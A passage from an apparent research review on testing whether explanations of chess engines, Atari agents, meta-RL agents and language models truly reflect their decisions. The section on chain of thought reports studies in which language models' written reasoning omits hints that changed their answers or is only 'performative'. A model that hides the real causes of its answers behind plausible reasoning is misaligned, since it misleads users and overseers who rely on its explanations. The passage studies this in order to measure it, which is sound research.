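5. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the system's original one at the first move where they differ. If the new move is worse, the program discards the explanation.
6. The next version trains on the remaining explanations, between 150,000 and 283,000 per round.

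The fourth step follows the rule behind game-tree search, a form of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a\,\big[-V(s_a)\big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of position $s$ for the player to move and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. Suppose the three analyses value the resulting positions at −0.5, +0.2 and +1.1 pawns for the opponent. For the player choosing, the moves are then worth +0.5, −0.2 and −1.1, and the first is best. The merged text takes its plan from the first analysis, and from the other two it takes the opponent's strong replies, which become the reasons for rejecting those moves. The next version must learn to write all this without playing the moves out.

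### How good are the moves and the explanations?

QUEEN's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rose from 1782 before the first round to 2697 after the seventh, with one drop from 2539 to 2434. The median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess is rated 2730. The table compares QUEEN with three general language models and C1-4B, a small model trained for chess puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scores out of 5 in the last three columns.

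| System | Elo | Good first move in puzzles | Whole line free of mistakes | Choice of lines | Chess concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 43.2% | – | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

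Each rating rests on 32 games, four against each of eight engines. By a standard calculation, that gives QUEEN's rating a standard error of up to about 80 points. The one fall during training could therefore be chance, and so could the gap to the median grandmaster, but the lead of almost 500 points over Gemini could not. The comparison is between a system with an engine's network inside it and language models playing without an engine. (C1-4B lost every game, so its rating is only nominal.)

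On the 1,000 puzzles, QUEEN's justifications were weaker than its moves. It led Gemini by nine points on the first move but by only two on the whole line, and the two-point lead could be chance. In 22.8% of the puzzles, QUEEN gave a good first move but supported it with a line that contained a mistake, compared with 15.6% for Gemini. On 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN's first move was acceptable 97.1% of the time and its whole line 66.6%.

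QUEEN's prose is weaker still. It scored 2.76 on the judge's scale for chess concepts, where a 2 means that most of the themes mentioned are false and a 3 means that the analysis is generally right but has serious errors. In one analysis published by Bhaskar and colleagues, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suspect that false descriptions survive the merging step. That seems likely, because Stockfish filters out bad moves in every round but nothing checks the descriptions.

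The ratings are uncertain. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier language-model judge on 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. The judge had access to engine analysis but still gave 39.8% of the commentaries at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. QUEEN's judge is a newer model and received Stockfish's best lines, but Bhaskar and colleagues report no human ratings to compare with its own. The judge also rated its own analyses and those of a system that had learned the format from it.

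### Does the prose give the reasons for the move?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and then adds an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN disagreed with Leela 53.8% of the time, so it does not simply copy Leela. But a system that chose its own moves and then invented reasons for them would also disagree with Leela, so the test can't show whether QUEEN's explanations give the real reasons for its moves.

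The merged explanations used for training are more likely to be faithful, because the same three analyses supplied the evaluations used to select the move. QUEEN learns to produce similar text without comparing those evaluations. In the printed examples, it names the best move before it discusses alternatives. Because QUEEN writes from left to right, its sentences about the alternatives cannot have helped it choose. They might still describe a comparison that took place inside the network, but nobody has tested this.

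Another experiment shows that the stated reasons and the choice of move can come from different sources without harming play. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's initial analyses with template-based explanations. Stockfish's neural network evaluated the moves for these explanations, while the reasons came from separate handwritten chess features. The resulting system was stronger than QUEEN at the start and after each of the first three rounds. After the third round, it had reached 2497, compared with QUEEN's 2346.

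C1-4B learned from explanations that were even less faithful. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the engine's solution to each puzzle and told it to write as if it were discovering the answer. They trained C1-4B on these texts and then with rewards for correct moves. Its explanations read like a search for the answer because they imitate texts describing a search that never happened. C1-4B solved 48.1% of test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for the model that wrote the texts.

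When a model is rewarded only for its moves, its reasoning can also stop matching them. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained a language model to name the best move, then used reinforcement learning. The model played well, but its written reasoning often no longer matched the move it chose. A model that had first learned to predict sequences of four to six moves played about as well, and its reasoning stayed consistent with its moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call this faithful reasoning, but reasoning can agree with a move without having produced it. A more direct test is to alter the explanation, for instance by hiding any mention of the move, as Parfenova does in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026).

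### BinProp: explanations as small programs

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) avoids having to judge prose by turning each explanation into a program. A motif is a Python function that returns True or False for any position. It might check whether the player to move has more material, or whether the opponent has a trapped bishop.

BinProp first builds a library of motifs. Over 100 steps, a language model proposes motifs and a program tests them on 200,000 positions, half of them good for the player to move and half bad. For a motif $f$, it calculates

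$$\Delta(f) = P(f=\text{True} \mid \text{good}) - P(f=\text{True} \mid \text{bad}).$$

The motif "ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, a difference $\Delta$ of 56 percentage points. A motif enters the library if its $\Delta$ is more than one point and it does not largely duplicate a stronger motif. The eight language models in the study each found between 11 and 44 motifs.

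To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp has Stockfish play on from both. Positions that follow the better move and keep its advantage are the positives, and positions that follow the weaker move are the negatives. BinProp then picks motifs that are usually true of the positives and false of the negatives, preferring those with a large $\Delta$. A language model turns these motifs into a contrastive explanation, such as "after this move the enemy king comes under pressure, and after the other it does not".

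### A motif that fails

Some motifs separate the two groups by accident. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the better move is a capture with a pawn on d4 and the weaker one a capture with the queen on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the first and false after the second. As a program, it could look like this:

```python
def motif(fen):
    board = chess.Board(fen)
    return board.piece_at(chess.D6) == chess.Piece(chess.PAWN, chess.BLACK)
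```

The pawn has little to do with the advantage. Press and Golubev add "nearby negatives" to expose such motifs. These are positions that also follow the better move, but in which the player has since made a weaker move and lost the advantage. The board looks much the same and the pawn is still on d6, so the motif wrongly returns True.

The generalization score is the lowest of three accuracies, measured on eight new positions of each kind:

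$$\text{score}(f) = \min\big(A_{\text{positive}},\, A_{\text{negative}},\, A_{\text{nearby}}\big).$$

Suppose the pawn motif correctly classifies all eight positives and all eight negatives but only one of the eight nearby negatives. Its average accuracy would be 71%, but its score would be 12.5%.

### Results for eight models and four games

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with direct prompting, in which the same language model generates three motifs from four positive and four negative examples. The table gives each method's average generalization score, in percent, on 100 test positions per game, with direct prompting first.

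| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 10.9 → 26.4 | 37.8 → 40.1 | 20.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 → 20.5 | 24.5 → 30.0 | 39.3 → 50.2 | 27.5 → 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 → 21.4 | 5.1 → 14.9 | 13.0 → 35.2 | 8.6 → 29.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 → 21.6 | 14.1 → 27.4 | 41.5 → 52.8 | 25.3 → 32.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 → 23.3 | 14.1 → 29.9 | 35.9 → 50.6 | 23.1 → 33.6 |
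| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 → 25.4 | 18.1 → 30.3 | 37.1 → 49.7 | 29.7 → 31.3 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 → 29.1 | 19.0 → 30.1 | 42.5 → 48.3 | 30.0 → 32.7 |
| Fable 5 | 3.1 → 29.6 | 15.9 → 31.4 | 35.5 → 24.1 | 26.9 → 32.7 |

BinProp raised the score in 31 of the 32 cases. The exception was Fable 5 in draughts, where BinProp did considerably worse than direct prompting. In chess, the gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was small enough that it could be due to chance.

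The scores are not easy to interpret, because a motif might gain points just by giving more varied answers. A motif that tossed a coin for every position would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35%, which is higher than any score in the chess column. Real motifs do worse because positions in the same group resemble one another, so a motif tends to give them all the same answer and can fail on a whole group at once. However, Press and Golubev found that motifs with higher scores do capture more useful chess knowledge. They built simple evaluators from random sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators whose motifs had higher average scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66).

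Which part of BinProp produces the gain is less clear. In shorter runs, three of four models did better when they proposed each motif without feedback on earlier attempts. Checking motifs against the example positions mattered far more. With the choice based on $\Delta$ alone, leaving out this check reduced Qwen3.5's score from 17.8% to 1.6%. Among the motifs that passed the check, a random choice did about as well as BinProp's ranking.

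Some motifs are also hard to understand. Fable 5 named one "Consolidated queenless material lead or dual margin-trump parity edge". Nineteen of its 20 motifs combine several ideas, so the same motif can be true for different reasons in different positions. When BinProp writes an explanation, it therefore records which part of the program returned True and which pieces were involved. In a game between Carlsen and Erigaisi, for instance, it recorded that White's bishop and queen attacked three squares near Black's king, while Black had no such attacks near White's king.

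### What chess players thought

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. Each question showed two positions and asked which explanation better accounted for one side's advantage. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the result is consistent with no preference.

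Players often disagreed. Two players who answered the same question made the same choice 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, players preferred BinProp in 74.6% of choices, but this left only 71 choices and an even wider interval. The study measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Explaining one's own move or another engine's

QUEEN explains its own recommendation, so it makes sense to ask whether its stated reasons led to the move. BinProp instead explains the difference between two moves that Stockfish has evaluated. Stockfish never runs the motifs used in these explanations, and Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. An explanation such as "the enemy king comes under pressure" is a claim about what tends to follow each move. The causal models of StarCraft II similarly describe the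 game rather than the agent's decision.

Anyone can check BinProp's claims by running the program on new positions. The score applies to the program, not to the sentences a language model writes from it. QUEEN's claim that a knight is well placed has no definition that can be run as a program. A researcher could translate QUEEN's sentences into motifs and score those, which would test whether the sentences are true of the game but not whether the reasons they give caused the choice.

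Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, judge explanations of an engine's play by a third standard, whether they help someone play. A language model turns a small tree of Stockfish's moves and the opponent's likely replies into a written plan, and a player tries to follow it against several replies. The plans helped language-model players in 100 puzzles, though usually less than the original tree did, so the wording lost some information. Including the names of relevant concepts, such as "fork", usually helped little. When Press and Golubev scored an adapted version of this method with Fable 5, it got 2.4%, compared with 5.1% for Kim and colleagues' method and 29.6% for BinProp. But a plan is meant to guide the next moves, and it can do that well without including any property that later positions share.

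The best move in chess depends only on the current board, apart from a few rules about earlier moves, but an RL² agent's best choice also depends on its history. QUEEN's cross-attention could in principle take the agent's memory as input instead of Leela's activity, and a program could generate practice questions from the agent's history, such as how often the left slot machine has paid. As with a probe, correct answers would not show that the agent's choice depended on the information the language model read from its memory.

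## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the agent?

The most direct test is to change the cause that the explanation gives and see whether the agent acts differently. Few studies do this. Most test whether people find an explanation convincing, whether it helps them predict the agent, or whether it is right about the game, and an explanation that is false of the agent can do well on all three. The evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning agents that play Atari games and from language models, not meta-RL agents.

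### One move, four tests

Suppose an agent in a maze game like Pac-Man reaches a junction and turns left, and the explanation is that a ghost was coming down the corridor on the right. In fact, the agent ignores ghosts at this junction. It turns right during the first 20 seconds of a game and left after that. This rule worked in training because the ghost usually reaches the corridor on the right after about 20 seconds.

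Suppose the agent passes the junction 100 times, 50 of them before the 20-second mark. The ghost is in the right-hand corridor on 2 of the early visits and 48 of the late ones. Someone who believes the explanation will predict a left turn when the ghost is there and a right turn when it isn't, and will be correct 96 times.

| Test | Question | Result for the ghost explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Do people find it convincing? | Passes: avoiding ghosts makes sense |
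| Prediction | Does it help people predict the agent? | Passes: 96 of 100 predictions are correct |
| Game | Does it describe the game correctly? | Passes: the ghost was there and would have caught the agent |
| Intervention | Does changing the stated cause change the action? | Fails: without the ghost, the agent still turns left |

The prediction and intervention tests disagree because they measure different probabilities:

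$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{no ghost}) = \tfrac{2}{50} = 4\%, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no ghost})) = \tfrac{50}{100} = 50\%.$$

Removing the ghost from every game would not change how often the agent turns left.

The human study of StarCraft II explanations was a prediction test, BinProp's generalization score is a game test, and the experiments that altered activity inside Leela and the Sokoban agents were intervention tests. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats helping an observer predict a model as a special case of faithfulness. This approach works only if the test includes cases that separate the stated cause from the factors that usually occur with it, such as a case where a ghost arrives after ten seconds.

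An intervention test can mislead too. Suppose another agent turns left if there is a ghost on the right or a power pill on the left. If both are present, removing the ghost alone would not change the agent's move, although the agent does respond to ghosts. The researcher would have to remove the pill first to see the ghost's effect.

### Testing claims from saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. One common method blurs a small region and measures how much the agent's preferences among actions change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. One claim was that a racing agent used the background color to tell the time of day. Only three of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence.

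Blurring changes only the pixels, so it can show that a patch of the screen matters without showing what the agent takes the patch to be. Atrey and colleagues therefore used Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers change the state of the game, for instance by moving an object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers, and a popular claim is that trained agents learn to aim at tunnels. The saliency map of the researchers' agent marked a tunnel strongly. If the mark meant that the agent recognized tunnels, it should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the wall sideways. Instead, the mark weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the mark, so it depended on where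 the tunnel was on the screen.

In Amidar, a maze game in which enemies chase the player, the map often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The same moves always produce the same game, so an agent could use the score to look up its next move, much as the invented agent uses the clock. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, to varying degrees, usually because it died early, so the score did influence its play. But the map marked the score about as strongly when the change did little harm as when it did a lot.

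The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies nearer or farther away, the marks on those enemies hardly changed.

In the Breakout and enemy experiments, the researchers measured changes in the saliency map, not in the agent's moves. The maps do not support the claims, but the agent may still aim at tunnels or avoid nearby enemies. The researchers also tested only one kind of agent. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations that other experiments can test.

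### Understanding an agent and knowing when to trust it

A counterfactual image shows a slightly altered scene in which the agent would supposedly act differently. For example, if an agent in Pac-Man avoids the shortest route to a pill, the image might remove a nearby ghost to suggest that the agent would take that route without it. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates such images by sorting screenshots by the action the agent chose, then training an image generator to turn a screenshot from one group into one that belongs in another while changing as little as possible.

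The user study used three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. One earned the most for eating blue ghosts, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned points for staying alive. Participants saw five scenes per agent and picked the objects they thought mattered most to it, scoring one point for each agent they got right.

| Participants saw | Number of people | Average score out of 3 |
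|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Scenes and images from an older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Scenes and GANterfactual-RL images | 23 | 1.65 |

Participants scored significantly better with the new images than with no images (p = 0.001) or with the older method (p = 0.038). To measure trust, the researchers asked participants which agent they would choose to play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of image significantly improved these choices. Knowing an agent's goal doesn't tell someone how well its strategy works. In this game, an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, although people often assume that the longest-surviving agent will also score the most.

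Participants who saw the new images were no more satisfied with their explanations than those who saw no images. Participants who saw images from the older method were less satisfied than those who saw none, even though their average score was higher.

Huber and colleagues also ran an intervention test, in which they fed altered scenes back to the agents. With the new method, the three Pac-Man agents took the intended action in 59%, 49% and 46% of cases, compared with 28%, 20% and 20% with the older method. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, because the agents normally see four successive frames but here received four copies of one frame, so nothing appeared to move.

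Even so, people learned about the agents' strategies from images that often failed to change the agent's action. An image without the ghost can correctly suggest that ghosts affect an agent's moves, even if removing that ghost would not have changed the move in question. A person who wants to know the reason for one move needs the stricter test of whether the image changes the agent's action.

### Recovering a chess move from its explanation

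Parfenova tested language models' explanations on 200 chess endgame puzzles from Lichess. In the main analysis, GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, with calculations, or as a teacher would. A program then removed the move and other chess notation from the text. A second model, the decoder, received the position and the masked explanation and tried to guess the move. If the explanation contains what distinguishes the move from others, the decoder should be able to guess correctly.

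When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the original move in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style. Llama-3.3-70B recovered it in 7% to 8%, and Qwen3-32B in 6% to 10%. All three recovered the puzzle's correct move less often, at most 9% of the time. This is unsurprising because GPT-4.1-mini had chosen the correct move in fewer than 10% of the puzzles, so most of its explanations were of wrong moves.

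On 50 of the puzzles, Parfenova varied the text that Llama and Qwen received along with the position. These are the rates at which they recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move:

| Text given with the position | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation without move notation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Explanation without any direct clues | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
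| Full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Most of the information about the move was in the notation. With the notation removed, the explanations helped so little that the gain could be due to chance. (The decoders often gave no readable move in these runs, which counted as a failure.)

These controls did not include GPT-4.1-mini as a decoder, so its much higher figure is difficult to interpret. It had originally chosen the moves and might have chosen many of them again from the position alone. The standard masking also left clues. In a check of 60 masked explanations, 57% still mentioned pawn promotion, which can be enough to identify a move in an endgame.

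Another experiment tested whether explanations affect a model's choice. Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in the 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation. With a brief explanation from a different puzzle, it ranked the correct move in its top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42%. With an unrelated explanation that included calculations, the share fell from 40% to 22%. An explanation can therefore influence a choice even when it has nothing to do with the position.

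Familiar chess vocabulary also made explanations easier to decode without making the moves much better. In pawn endings, the decoder recovered 55% of moves when the explanation mentioned a typical theme, such as a passed pawn, and 26% when it did not. The moves were correct 14% of the time when the explanation mentioned a theme and 11% when it did not.

Recoverability is only a proxy for faithfulness, as Parfenova acknowledges. A model could choose a move out of habit and then write a false justification that is easy to decode because it fits no other move. A faithful explanation could also fail to be decoded if the masking removed the real reason or the decoder plays chess badly. The models in this study are well behind the current best, and GPT-4.1-mini often proposed illegal moves, so the results provide little evidence about how faithfully a strong player would explain itself.

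### Do language models write down their real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. One way to test this reasoning is to add a cue to the prompt that could change the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used cues such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported that such reasoning models generally mention cues more often than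 other models do.

Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of these cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Acknowledgment was least common for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) and most common for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4%). Keyword searches found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

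The rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. On the same cases, one method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, they gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, using a setting that reduces randomness. If the model's answer changed to the hinted one by chance, its explanation would be right to leave out the hint, but the test would count the omission as unfaithful.

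A hint test can show that a model left out one known cause, but not whether the reasons it gave are true. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a way to test those reasons by changing the factors the model cited as decisive and checking whether the model's behavior changes as its reasoning implies.

A related test measures whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. In a typical pair, a model had to say whether a patient had heart disease, and then do the same for a patient who differed in one or two respects. Other language models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their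 accuracy with it, the score is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

An explanation that raises predictors' accuracy from 75% to 80% has a gain of 20%, because it removes a fifth of their errors. Explanations from the 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

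Much of the gain does not require a model to know anything special about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The gain for the Claude models fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the largest drop in any family was from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers take the remaining difference as a sign of self-knowledge, which would then account for only a small part of what makes the explanations useful.

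*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behavior in more ordinary conversations and got a less favorable result. An AI investigator proposed causes for each behavior, edited the prompt to change them, and sampled new answers. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of random-number code because its two parameters were named "max" and "min". The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

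The researchers then asked two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own odd behavior. These explanations did not help observers predict the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from Mayne's because the tasks differ. A model that classifies patients from a short list of features has few possible reasons for its answer, while a mistake in a long conversation could have many causes. Training the models to write better explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

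Researchers can also change the written reasoning itself. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of change explains little of the difference between these rates, since altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic. The model apparently did not need its written reasoning on easy problems.

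Jia and Mu used small, older models, and one with special training in reasoning was less likely to follow the false step. They also point out that their test measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. A model may follow a false step because it appears in the text, as Qwen2.5-32B did with the irrelevant chess explanations. Its answer may also be fixed long before the text ends, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers call such reasoning "performative".

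### What a test for a meta-RL agent needs

For a meta-RL agent, the stated cause may be something it learned a few steps earlier. For example, an agent might be in a room with a button, a lever and a door. The button works the door in half the trials, and the lever works it in the other half. The working control opens the door on 80% of tries, the other one never does, and the door closes again after each success. The agent earns a coin each time the door opens. It presses the button, nothing happens, and it pulls the lever.

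By Bayes' rule, the probability that the button is the working control is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac16.$$

A good explanation would be that the button probably doesn't work, since it failed once. To test it, a researcher can alter the wiring or the result of the first press and see how the action and the explanation change.

| Working control | First press of the button | What the agent should do next | What the explanation should give as the reason |
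|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | Fails | Pull the lever | The button probably doesn't work |
| Button | Opens the door | Press the button again | The button works |
| Button | Fails by chance | Pull the lever | The button probably doesn't work |

The first two rows test whether the explanation changes when the task's causal structure changes and the agent has seen evidence of it. They would also expose an agent that simply alternates between the controls. In the third row, the wiring has changed but the agent has seen the same evidence as in the first, so the explanation must stay the same. If it changed, it would depend on information about the room that the agent does not have.

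The explanation should also change as the agent gathers evidence. If the agent tries the button again and it fails, the probability that it works falls from 1/6 to 1/26, and "probably" should become "almost certainly". This assumes that the agent updates correctly. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation has to give the agent's mistaken estimate, and would then fail the game test because it is wrong about the room.

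Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because these agents can memorize what happened. In an RL² agent, the memory of one altered button press would carry over into all later choices. Each replay should therefore start from a copy of the agent's memory saved before the press. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random, the researcher also needs many replays to see whether the change made the agent more or less likely to choose the lever.
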